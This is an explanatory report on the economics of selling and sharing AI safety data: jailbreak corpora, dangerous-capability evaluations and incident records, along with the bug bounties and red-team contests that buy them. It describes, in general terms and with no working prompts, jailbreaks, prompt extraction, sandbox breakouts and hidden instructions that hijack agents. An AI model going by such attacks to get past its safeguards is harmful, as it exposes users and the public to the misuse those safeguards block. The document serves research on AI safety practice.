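# Why markets for AI safety data struggle: red-team findings, dangerous-capability evaluations and incident records

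## What is safety-relevant data, and who holds it and wants it?

Safety-relevant data records how AI systems fail or could do harm, and it comes in three main kinds. Jailbreak corpora collect inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can help cause serious harm. Incident records describe events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

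These records are often useful to people other than their holders. A company that learns how a rival's chatbot failed can check its own for the same problem, and an insurer can use records of past losses to set premiums. Yet few records are for sale, and their holders share only some of them. The reasons are partly economic and partly legal, and they depend on what a record contains.

### Jailbreak corpora

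A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. People find jailbreaks mostly through red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The practice comes from the military and cybersecurity. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) describes the four usual steps for AI: organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to fix the system and test later models. A jailbreak corpus is a collection of the inputs tried in such work, usually with the model's responses and a record of which attempts succeeded.

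Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot never to reveal a staff discount code, and a tester gets the code out anyway. *SoK* (2025) presents JailbreakDB, a public corpus with five columns for such a case: the shop's standing instructions, the tester's message, whether the message is a jailbreak attempt, its source, and a label for the tactic. Separate result records hold the model's response, the verdict of the human or automated judge, and the number of queries. The corpus contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and about 1.1 million harmless prompts for comparison.

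The mark in JailbreakDB shows only that someone attempted a jailbreak, and finding out whether the attempt worked takes labour. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses a set of 400 prompts and responses that three people sorted into failed, partial and successful. It also uses 330 responses in which the model had not plainly refused, and only 73 of those counted as successful jailbreaks. A buyer of a bare list of prompts would therefore learn little about how weak any model is.

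Developers' own red teams produce red-team findings, as do contractors, academics and hobbyists. The main costs are skilled labor and, for automated attacks, computing. Old jailbreaks circulate freely. The valuable ones are recent and still work, and usually the developer or the person who found them holds them.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation has three parts that are easy to confuse: the questions, the answers (including any marking scheme), and the results. A test for bakers is a harmless example. The question describes a dough that has stopped rising and asks for the cause. The answer key lists the causes that a marker should accept. The result is that a model got seven out of ten questions right, while professional bakers averaged six. A real evaluation has the same structure, but its questions are about subjects such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

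For example, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI tested its GPT-4o model with biology questions and detailed marking schemes it wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a version of the model that did not refuse risky questions. It published the pass rates, along with a score of 69% on a separate automated set of questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Publishing that score teaches nobody how to make a weapon, but publishing a full answer key could.

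*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), by contrast, made its questions public. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The remaining questions test precursors to hazardous knowledge and closely related topics, so a high score is indirect evidence that a model is dangerous. The set cost more than $200,000, or at least $48 a question.

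Tests closer to real work probably cost more per item, because few people can write and check them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks that involve writing code, used biology PhDs with at least two years of programming experience as its human experts. It noted that the field has no agreed definition of an expert. These tests come mainly from frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), specialist firms, academic groups and government institutes.

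### Incident records

In November 2022 the chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and he overpaid. A tribunal later ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* records the event with a title, a date, a one-paragraph description, the alleged developer and deployer (both the airline), the person harmed, six attached reports and a classification of the harm. It identifies the system only as the airline's website chatbot, with no model or version. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from the news. Its entry, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), covers the same event with an AI-written summary.

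Near misses belong in the category too, though not everyone counts them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) includes an event if the system set off a chain that could readily have caused harm and something outside the system stopped it. Examples are a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, and a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify, because its own safeguard worked.

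The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) instead reserves "incident" for events that lead to harm and uses "hazard" for those that plausibly could. Counts depend on this choice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled three public databases into 1,901 incidents after screening out hazards and events without harm, so that figure excludes near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

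The companies that develop or deploy AI hold the fullest records, and keeping them is an ongoing expense. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen live conversations, slower classifiers that re-examine the flagged ones, periodic log reviews, and staff who sort the alerts. Automated monitoring still misses some incidents, and they cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents.

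Public databases are much cheaper to run but hold less information. They include only what someone has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) adds that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not industry. It cites an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

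Better forms would help only to a limited extent. The OECD framework has 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's link to the event, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version, the size of the loss and the steps to reproduce the failure are optional, though an insurer or another developer would want those fields most.

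### Who could use the records

Rival developers have reason to want this data because many jailbreaks and other flaws transfer between companies' systems, as *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* stresses. A jailbreak that works on one model is a reason to test others. Rivals could also use evaluation questions to check their own models before release.

Businesses that deploy someone else's model want to know how it fails before they sign, because they will bear most of the resulting loss. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Other large developers offer similar terms.

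Insurers need to know how often losses happen and how large they are, and for AI they have poor data on both. CSIS lists losses ranging from the Air Canada award to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the developer Anthropic, and attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content. That grouping is too broad, because a copyright dispute and a wrong answer about fares are different risks. Underwriters need good records to price them separately, and existing records do not sort losses that way. The insurer Allianz says that many AI losses fall under headings such as cyber or product liability, and that most insurers are not yet set up to track them (Hinton, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, 2026). Two RAND researchers studying whether AI is insurable worked from public incident databases, federal lawsuits, state laws and insurers' regulatory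 filings (Hinton, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, 2026).

Researchers use all three kinds of record to build defences and to find out why systems fail. The public material is weak on why systems fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compared four general incident repositories and found that none requires reports to explain the mechanism behind an AI agent's failure. Governments want the data to see which systems are dangerous and whether their own rules work.

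Attackers also want some of this data. A working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and a detailed answer key to a weapons question may be more dangerous than the jailbreak. Incident records are less useful to attackers, although an account of a successful fraud can show others how to repeat it.

### Four terms from economics

A good is nonrival if one party can use it without leaving less of it for others, and rival otherwise. A cake is rival, but its recipe is nonrival because the cook still has it after a neighbour copies it.

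A good is excludable if its holder can keep it from people who do not pay. A cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, but a town cannot stop residents who did not help pay for its fireworks from watching them. Safety-relevant data is excludable while it stays on the holder's servers, but much less so once a copy leaves them.

Free riding means benefiting from something that others produce or fund without contributing to it. For example, a developer free rides if it uses its rivals' test results to fix its model but publishes none of its own results.

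Disclosure risk is the risk that revealing a record will harm its holder or the public. The record could be misused, lead to lawsuits or penalties, damage the holder's reputation or help its rivals. For example, a householder who tells the whole street that the back door does not lock warns the neighbours, but may also alert a burglar or a future buyer.

### Selling, sharing and reporting

Holders of safety records can sell them, share them for free, or report them when the law requires it. These routes face different obstacles, so a remedy for one may not help another.

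Buyers need to be able to judge a good before they can agree on a price. This is difficult with information because a buyer cannot value it before seeing it and need not pay for it afterward, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow identified that is known as the information paradox.

Those who share safety data instead of selling it give up payment, the most direct reason to hand it over, and can only hope to get something useful back. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have agreed to exchange some safety information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes sharing as continuous, running in several directions and heavily dependent on trust. The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or giving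 competitors an advantage.

Laws in the European Union and California provide for mandatory reporting, which removes a company's choice about whether to share. A defined event triggers a report, and information goes only from the company to the authority. The difficulty is then how to define the event. If the definition is too narrow, the authority misses early warnings, and if it is too broad, serious cases get lost among trivial ones. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, and it argues that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme can itself trigger a duty to report. Its members gain from narrow duties because they are among the companies that would have to file the reports, but companies do have the incentive it describes.

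The table sets the three kinds of data against the obstacles that come up most often.

| Kind of data | Can a buyer inspect it safely? | Does it keep its value when copied? | Whom does disclosure hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak corpus | No. Whoever reads a working jailbreak has it | Only in part. Entries fade as developers fix the flaws | The public, if attackers get it; the developer of the vulnerable model |
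| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Results, yes. Questions and answers, no | Results do. Questions lose value if models train on them | The public, if answers are hazardous; the developer, if results are alarming |
| Incident record | Usually, once private details are out | Yes, and pooling adds to it | The company involved; people whom the record identifies |

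## Why is it hard to sell data the buyer cannot inspect first?

### Arrow's argument

Kenneth Arrow described the information paradox in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), a paper about why competitive markets invest too little in research. He thought that information should ideally be free once it exists, but he also examined what happens when its owner tries to sell it. He found that the buyer and the seller each face a problem.

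Any customer can copy the information at little or no cost and pass it on, which is a problem for the seller. The buyer faces the paradox that inspecting information means acquiring it. Engineers who read a list of jailbreaks still know them even if they decline to buy, whereas someone who test-drives a car has to give it back.

Arrow noted that the paradox would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information, because the buyer could inspect it first and would still need permission to use it. He doubted that any law could go that far. It is hard to define one item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar items, productive use reveals at least part of it, and employees who change firms take it with them. All of these problems apply to safety-relevant data. For example, two testers can word the same attack differently, and it would be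 hard to say which of them owned it.

Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect a piece of information might judge it by the average value of that class of information in the past. Such a buyer will overpay for poor items and offer too little for good ones.

### A sale that never happens

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the paradox as a simple game. The game is the baseline for the paper's proposal, in which AI agents bargain inside a secure enclave. A seller has information worth v to a buyer, and only the seller knows v. The seller chooses to show an amount worth d, from nothing to all of it, and retains a fraction k of the value of whatever is not shown.

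If the buyer pays a price P for what it has seen, it gains d − P and the seller ends up with P + k(v − d). If the buyer takes what it has seen without paying, it gains d and the seller is left with k(v − d). The buyer therefore does better by taking at any price above zero. The seller anticipates this and shows nothing. The buyer will not pay for something unseen, so no sale takes place, and the seller keeps kv while the buyer gets nothing.

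Suppose a tester has a set of jailbreaks worth $200,000 to a developer and $100,000 to the tester if unsold, so k is one half. A price of $150,000 for the whole set, or $75,000 for half of it, would split the gain from trade equally.

| How much the tester shows | If the developer pays | If the developer takes it unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No sale: tester $100,000, developer $0 | Nothing to take |
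| Half | Tester $125,000, developer $25,000 | Tester $50,000, developer $100,000 |
| All | Tester $150,000, developer $50,000 | Tester $0, developer $200,000 |

Both parties would prefer an honest sale of the whole set to no sale, but they do not get one because the developer's best choice in the second and third rows is to take the set without paying. The lost sale wastes $100,000, the difference between the set's value to the developer and its value to the tester.

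The game leaves out contracts, reputation and repeated dealings, all of which might help. It also assumes that the seller loses whatever the buyer sees, although the seller keeps a copy that it could offer to someone else. This assumption is fairly accurate for jailbreaks, because a developer that has seen an attack will probably fix the flaw, leaving the attack worth little to anyone else. It is less accurate for incident records, because a second insurer can still pay for a record that the first saw for free. The holder therefore loses less by showing the record, but the first insurer still has no reason to pay.

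### Why good sellers leave

When the seller withholds the information, the buyer has to guess its quality. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that Arrow's paradox therefore leads to a second problem, adverse selection. When buyers cannot tell good information from bad, they offer an average price. Holders of good information find that price too low and leave the market, so the average quality of what remains falls.

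*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines this problem using the market for used cars, where "lemons" are bad cars. Owners know the quality of their cars but buyers do not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price. In the paper's numerical example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold.

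At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars with a quality above 0.75 also withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.375, and the average car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades. If owners knew as little as buyers, the average car on offer would have a quality of 1 and be worth 1.5 to a buyer, and any price between 1 and 1.5 would suit both sides.

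Akerlof also used the model to explain how dishonesty harms a market. Cheated buyers lose money, but the larger loss may be the honest business that dishonest sellers drive away. Jailbreak corpora face this danger because anyone can download hundreds of thousands of old jailbreak prompts, reword some of them and offer them as new.

### An example with 400 prompts

An example with invented figures shows how the two problems combine. A set of 400 attack prompts is worth $200,000 to a developer if it is fresh, meaning that the attacks still work and the developer does not know them. A stale set is worth nothing. The developer cannot tell fresh sets from stale ones without seeing the prompts, and it believes that 30% of the sets on offer are fresh. It will therefore pay at most 30% of $200,000, or $60,000.

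Holders of fresh sets can earn $100,000 elsewhere, perhaps by using the prompts in their own testing business, so they turn down $60,000 and leave the market. Only stale sets remain, and a developer that understands this will offer nothing. Fresh sets would stay on the market only if they made up at least half of all sets, because only then would the average set be worth at least $100,000.

A sample can prove the data's quality but also give away most of its value. Suppose a fresh set of 400 prompts is worth $200,000 to a developer, and the holder shows it 40 of them. These remove all doubt about the set's quality, but they also reveal the pattern behind 80% of it. The developer can now defend against that 80% without buying anything, so the rest is worth only $40,000 to it.

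The holder's alternatives have probably become worse too, because the set loses value for other uses if the developer fixes the flaws it has learned about. If that value also falls by 80%, the $100,000 alternative falls to $20,000, and the developer can offer just over that. A careful holder will foresee this and refuse to show the sample.

How much a sample reveals depends on how many different tactics the set contains. If the 400 prompts were unrelated, 40 of them would reveal about a tenth of the value, and the remaining 360 would still be worth about $180,000. If they were variations on five tactics, almost any sample of 40 would reveal all five.

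Experiments suggest that a sample with one example of each jailbreak tactic can give a buyer much, but not all, of the protection the full dataset would. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defences that developers can update after seeing a new jailbreak. After one example of each tactic, two of the defences, one that retrains a filter and one that matches patterns in text, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold. The defences also reduced the success of altered versions of the attacks, though some worked better than others, and models generally refused more harmless requests afterwards.

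Measuring a dataset's quality without showing the buyer a sample would avoid this problem. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) proposes a mechanism that lets both sides learn how useful a dataset is to the buyer before the seller sets a price. For jailbreaks, the natural measure would be the share of prompts that work on the developer's model, but someone would have to run the prompts on that model without letting the developer record them.

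### How the problem differs by kind of data

The example turns on how much one part of the data reveals about the rest, and this varies between the three kinds of record.

Even describing a jailbreak may give too much away. A seller who mentions only which safeguard fails has already given the developer something valuable, because its engineers now know where to look. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a larger case, the atomic bomb project of the Second World War. Just the news that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had succeeded would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends.

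The result of a dangerous-capability evaluation can be as short as one sentence, such as "The model helped novices no more than an internet search did." A buyer who hears that sentence has the main finding, and the seller cannot offer half of it as a sample. A tester can avoid this problem by agreeing a fee before running the test, when there is no result to give away yet.

The questions in an evaluation are easier to describe safely. A seller can say how many there are, what subjects they cover, who wrote them and how well human experts scored. But the buyer may not ask about the right things. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item on sale can lift 10,000 pounds while using very little petrol. The item turns out to be an elephant, and the buyer had not thought to ask how much water it drinks. Someone buying evaluation questions might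 similarly forget to ask whether the questions are already in the training data of the models to be tested. If they are, a high score may show only that a model has memorised the answers.

How hard it is to sell incident records depends largely on the buyer. Other airlines could learn most of what they needed from the headline about Air Canada's chatbot, so they would pay little for the full file. An insurer needs many records that give the size of each loss, its cause and the system involved. A sample of ten records from a thousand would show the insurer whether the seller had filled in those fields, while revealing very little of what the other 990 contain. Large pools of incident records are therefore easier to sell by sample than red-team findings or dangerous-capability evaluations.

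Samples do not remove every doubt about a pool of data, however. A company selling its own incident records could leave out the most embarrassing ones, and an insurer buying the records could not easily tell.

### Evidence from start-ups

It is hard to measure how often fear of disclosure prevents deals, because deals that never happen leave little evidence. The best-known attempt concerns corporate venture capital, in which an established company invests in a start-up. The company wants to see the invention before investing, but the start-up fears the company will copy it.

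Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, analysed 1,646 start-ups that received funding during the 1990s. Where the law protected inventions weakly, a company was less likely to invest in a start-up whose invention targeted the company's own industry. Where protection was strong, a shared industry made investment more likely. They concluded that many deals never happen because the corporation insists on seeing the invention and the entrepreneur, fearing imitation, may not want to show it.

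The reversal is the most persuasive part of the study. If companies simply disliked funding possible competitors, we would expect them to avoid start-ups in their own industry under both kinds of protection. An undated article in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes an earlier version of the study with consistent results. In a matched sample of 258 start-ups and 74 corporate investors, deals were less likely when the two firms' products could replace each other and more likely when the products complemented each other.

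The study only infers fear from the pattern of deals and does not observe anyone refusing to disclose. Every start-up in the sample found funding, so those that told nobody about their technology and raised nothing are missing. Industries with strong patents, such as pharmaceuticals, also differ from information technology in ways unrelated to secrecy. Fear of copying evidently does not stop all such deals. According to the magazine article, much corporate venture capital goes to sectors where patents work poorly, because investing may be the only way to see a secretive firm's technology.

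A later finding appears to contradict the study. Global Venturing's *Entrepreneurial success and CVC* (2018) reports research in which hardly any technological knowledge flowed from start-ups to their corporate investors, while start-ups learned a significant amount from them. Imitation may therefore be rarer than entrepreneurs fear, though even exaggerated fear can prevent a deal. The research also covered only relationships that had formed, so it may have missed the start-ups most at risk of being copied.

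A tester selling a new jailbreak is most like a start-up that has weak legal protection for its idea and is dealing with an investor from its own industry. A patent would help the tester little because patent offices publish applications. The most likely buyers also have their own red teams looking for the same flaws. The analogy is imperfect because a start-up sells a share in its future, while a tester sells a finding that may be out of date within months.

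### Confidentiality agreements

The usual legal solution is a contract in which the buyer promises not to use what it sees unless it pays. Such promises rest partly on trade-secret law, which protects valuable information that a business keeps confidential. The law professor Camilla Hrdy describes the conventional view that this law makes it easier to share information while keeping it protected. She quotes the US Supreme Court's 1974 warning that without it, holders of secrets would hoard them.

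A promise is useful only if the seller can show that the buyer broke it. Anton and Yao (2008) explain in *Attracting Skeptical Buyers* that this is difficult because a court has to find out who knew what and when, and whether the buyer used the information. This is hardest when the buyer is developing similar knowledge itself, as AI developers usually are. They change their safeguards often, and an outsider who sees that a jailbreak has stopped working cannot tell whether the developer used the tester's sample, found the flaw itself or closed it by accident.

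The same uncertainty makes buyers reluctant to sign confidentiality agreements. An honest developer that looks at a tester's findings, turns them down and later fixes the same flaw through its own work could be sued. Anton and Yao cite a survey of 243 corporations in which nearly half would not examine an unsolicited idea until its owner waived confidentiality.

Their model explains why sellers agree to this. Buyers cannot tell in advance whether a seller's idea is strong or weak. Insisting on confidentiality keeps buyers away, so a seller with a strong idea may waive it to attract more of them. A seller with a weak idea then has to do the same or lose potential buyers. Once everyone has waived confidentiality, the seller with the strong idea must reveal more of it to stand out, without legal protection.

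Confidentiality agreements probably work better when the two sides already have a contract and the buyer has said what information it wants. They help least when the seller is a stranger with a single valuable finding.

### Reputation

Other sellers may avoid a buyer that has cheated one of them. Anton and Yao suggest that reputation matters most where courts are unreliable or out of reach. Accusations of theft can hurt a company when it tries to raise money or buy ideas from others.

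Reputation should discourage some cheating in AI, since there are few frontier developers and testers talk to one another. Some bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report flaws, ask for an abstract before the full finding, so testers who send one rely on the sponsor's reputation. But reputation has the same weakness as a contract, because other testers can punish only the cheating they learn about, and they can't tell a developer that quietly used a sample from one that found the flaw itself.

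The seller's reputation may help more, because it addresses the lemons problem. A firm whose earlier sets were all fresh can ask for more than the average price. Akerlof observed that merchants who can recognise quality and guarantee it may earn as much as the whole difference between what owners and buyers think a car is worth. A broker who tested jailbreak sets and refunded the price of stale ones would fill that role. However, a new seller has no record, and the broker would have to see the jailbreaks, so the seller would fear copying by the broker instead of the developer.

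### Threatening to tell a rival

A seller who has revealed an idea to one buyer can still charge for not revealing it to others. Anton and Yao model this in *Expropriation and inventions* (1994) and summarise the model in *The Sale of Ideas* (2002). In the model, the seller shows the whole idea to one firm in private, with no contract. The firm then pays because the seller could otherwise sell the idea to a competitor and destroy the firm's profit from being the only one to have it.

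An idea might earn a firm $1 million if nobody else has it and nothing if a rival has it too. Once the firm has heard the idea, it could use it without paying, but it would risk losing the $1 million because the seller could then go to the rival. The firm does better to pay the seller enough to make a deal with the rival unattractive.

The threat to tell a rival depends on the value of exclusivity, which is often low for safety-relevant data. A developer that learns of a jailbreak in its own model gains by fixing it, and gains nearly as much even if a rival also fixes the same flaw. The threat would be stronger if the rival could use the finding in its marketing, or if the data included an unusually good set of evaluation questions that gave its owner a lead.

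A tester could frighten the developer far more by threatening to publish the jailbreak. But publishing it would put the public at risk, and demanding money to stay silent might amount to extortion. An honest seller is less able to use this threat when the record is more dangerous.

### Showing part and selling the rest

In the game that ended without a sale, part of the problem was that the buyer could take whatever it saw. A seller can reduce this risk by showing only part of the information. Burstein (2012), in *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property*, argues that markets for information can therefore thrive without patents or similar rights. According to Techdirt's *Research Shows* (2012), his central idea is that a holder can often share some of the information while withholding the key points, and can use contracts and professional norms to protect the rest.

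Anton and Yao (2002) show how a seller can signal the value of an idea by revealing part of it. The seller gives some knowledge away to two competing buyers and puts up money as a bond. The buyers then offer contracts that pay the seller well if the idea succeeds and take some or all of the bond if it fails. A seller with little left to reveal would probably lose money, so being willing to give knowledge away and accept such a contract is a sign that the rest is valuable.

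The less money a seller can put up as a bond, the more knowledge the seller has to give away and the less there is left to sell. This is a problem for independent testers, who are unlikely to have much money to put up. The contracts also need an outcome that a court can check, such as profit. Whether a jailbreak works is easier to check than profit, but the developer controls the model and could fix the flaw before the test.

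Hörner and Skrzypacz's *Selling Information* (2016) shows when it is best for a seller to give some information away at the start and sell the rest in small pieces. Small pieces limit what each side can lose at any moment. A buyer that takes one piece without paying gets only that piece and gives up the chance to buy the others. The seller still receives only part of the information's value, but adding a third party can raise this amount to the maximum.

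Selling data in batches should suit incident records, since an insurer learns something new from each batch. It should also work for evaluation questions, provided that they test different things. It fails for a result that fits in one sentence, and it helps little with a jailbreak set if the buyer can learn the pattern behind most of the other prompts from the first twenty.

Hörner and Skrzypacz frame their model around a worker who can prove her competence to a firm that might hire her. Jailbreak testers may do better to apply the model this way. A tester can prove her competence by giving a developer one or two good findings for free, then charge for the next month's work.

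## What do bug bounties and red-team contracts buy, and what do they leave out?

Despite these problems, some testers sell their findings through bug bounties, contests and contracts with testing firms. How much the information paradox hurts them depends on when they have to show the finding and who sees it.

### How Mozilla's 0DIN buys a flaw

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bug bounty for generative AI called the 0Day Investigative Network, or 0DIN. Most bounties buy flaws in the sponsor's own products. 0DIN buys flaws in other companies' models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Under its terms of October 2026, a sale goes as follows:

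1. The tester sends an abstract that describes the flaw in general terms and lists the affected models.
2. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay.
3. The tester decides whether to go on and, if so, submits the full details.
4. 0DIN tries to confirm the flaw within two weeks, while the tester keeps it confidential.
5. If the two sides agree a contract, 0DIN pays within 30 days. The tester stays silent until public disclosure.
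6. 0DIN sends the affected developer an overview, and the developer can ask for the full report. 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model once it judges that the flaw no longer matters much for mainstream models.

0DIN sets a stricter timetable for flaws in applications built on a model. A developer that responds has up to 120 days to fix the flaw before 0DIN publishes it.

This order eases the inspection problem because the tester learns the likely price before revealing much. A tester who hopes for $5,000 but is offered "$500 to $1,000" can decline, having revealed only the abstract. Paying only after confirming that the flaw is real also protects 0DIN from buying a jailbreak that no longer works.

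The tester still takes a risk at the third step, because the price range is not a binding offer, 0DIN describes its bounties as discretionary, and 0DIN sees everything before any contract exists. But cheating would be easier to spot here than in a direct sale to a developer. A developer can fix a flaw without telling anyone, whereas 0DIN uses a finding mainly by publishing it or selling it to subscribers, and the tester could notice either.

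### What 0DIN pays and how it resells

0DIN's *Program Scope* listed these prices in June 2026.

| What the tester can do | Price |
|---|---|
| Make a model reveal its standing instructions (prompt extraction) | $100 |
| Get past a model's safety rules (guardrail jailbreak) | $500 to $1,000 |
| Break out of the isolated space where a model runs code (interpreter jailbreak) | $2,500 |
| Put harmful or misleading material into what a model reads or writes (content manipulation) | $5,000 |
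| Extract a model's learned parameters (weights disclosure) | $15,000 |

The list marks prompt extraction as not applicable for every model it names, and for Anthropic's Claude models it excludes jailbreaks that only produce information about illicit substances. But under the October terms, a guardrail jailbreak can be rated up to "High" in severity and earn as much as $5,000. Ordinary jailbreaks are probably cheap because so many people can find them.

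0DIN can afford to buy flaws in models it does not own because it sells what it learns. Its threat feed is a subscription service for companies that use AI. Each entry gives the affected models, the type of attack, sample prompts and responses, test results, and rules for detecting similar attempts. Free users can see the dashboard and basic details of each report, and can download packs of automated tests. Only paying teams and companies can see the prompts and responses.

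0DIN also used thousands of attacks from the bounty to train a product that screens prompts before they reach a model. Because the data is nonrival, one jailbreak bought for $500 can earn money from many customers. Under the published terms, Mozilla may use every submission, and the tester gets none of this later income. The developer of the flawed model also gets the report, and the terms mention no charge for it.

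### The developers' own bounties

OpenAI runs separate bounties for biology, safety and security. The biology programme pays for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards across a whole set of questions. In July 2026 OpenAI made the programme permanent and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Testers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

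A universal jailbreak earns at least 50 times what 0DIN's list offers for an ordinary one. It is much harder to find and far more dangerous if it leaks. The agreement also bars the tester from offering the method to anyone else, so part of the reward presumably pays the tester to keep it secret.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March. It covers flaws such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, but excludes jailbreaks. Quinn reports a maximum reward of $7,500. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside the listed categories if the report shows a direct path to harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

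OpenAI explained a similar exclusion when it launched its security bounty in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company as saying that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This argument has some merit, because a programmer can often correct a software flaw by changing a few lines, but a jailbreak may exploit a tendency that runs through the whole model. However, the *Rapid Response* experiments showed that single examples are still useful for defence.

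Few people seem to have earned much from OpenAI's safety bounty. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical essay from 2026, counted only six rewarded reports, with an average payout over the previous three months of $250, the minimum payment. The likeliest explanation, according to the essay, is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but it also considers that too few people know of the programme or that OpenAI defines eligible flaws narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts and rejects.

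Anthropic similarly excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its security bounty under the May 2026 terms, and asks people to email such findings instead. It has paid for universal jailbreaks through separate programmes. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a 2025 offer of up to $25,000 for breaking an unreleased safeguard. The essay gives the current maximum as $35,000, again with selected testers and a non-disclosure agreement.

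In 2026 Anthropic also began accepting reports of jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. The company announced no prices but proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. Reviewers score how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. If developers adopted a common scale, a seller could state a score that an independent tester had confirmed, and a buyer would know roughly how severe the jailbreak was without seeing it. However, Anthropic designed the scale for discussing risk with governments and other companies, and has not proposed using it to set prices.

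Other developers buy less. According to the essay, Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products but nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers in July 2025. It found that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounties and that Meta's covered only privacy and security flaws.

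### Contests and red-team firms

In an attack contest, the organiser supplies the models and scenarios, and participants compete for prizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for frontier developers, runs a public platform for such contests. Its largest competition offered $300,000 for attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent will read (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the competition.

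Joint sponsors share the cost of finding attacks that may work on several models. Each sponsor benefits from attacks found on its rivals' models only if the rules allow it to see those attacks.

The contest format also avoids most of the inspection problem. The organiser announces the prizes before anyone attacks, and its own system records whether each attack works, so nobody has to negotiate over a finding that one side has not seen. A contest does little for a tester who already has a jailbreak and wants to sell it elsewhere.

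Gray Swan also runs private contests for frontier developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. Vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack frontier models, because it takes more technical skill than it did in 2024. At that time, the top performer on the platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and attackers usually broke even the better-protected models within about a day.

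A testing firm's contract with the developer determines whether the firm may resell its results, and few of these contracts are public. If the contract doesn't mention ownership, US copyright law usually leaves the rights to a written report with the independent contractor who wrote it. But owning the copyright gives the firm little to sell, because copyright protects only the wording, and anyone who learns of a reported flaw can describe it in other words.

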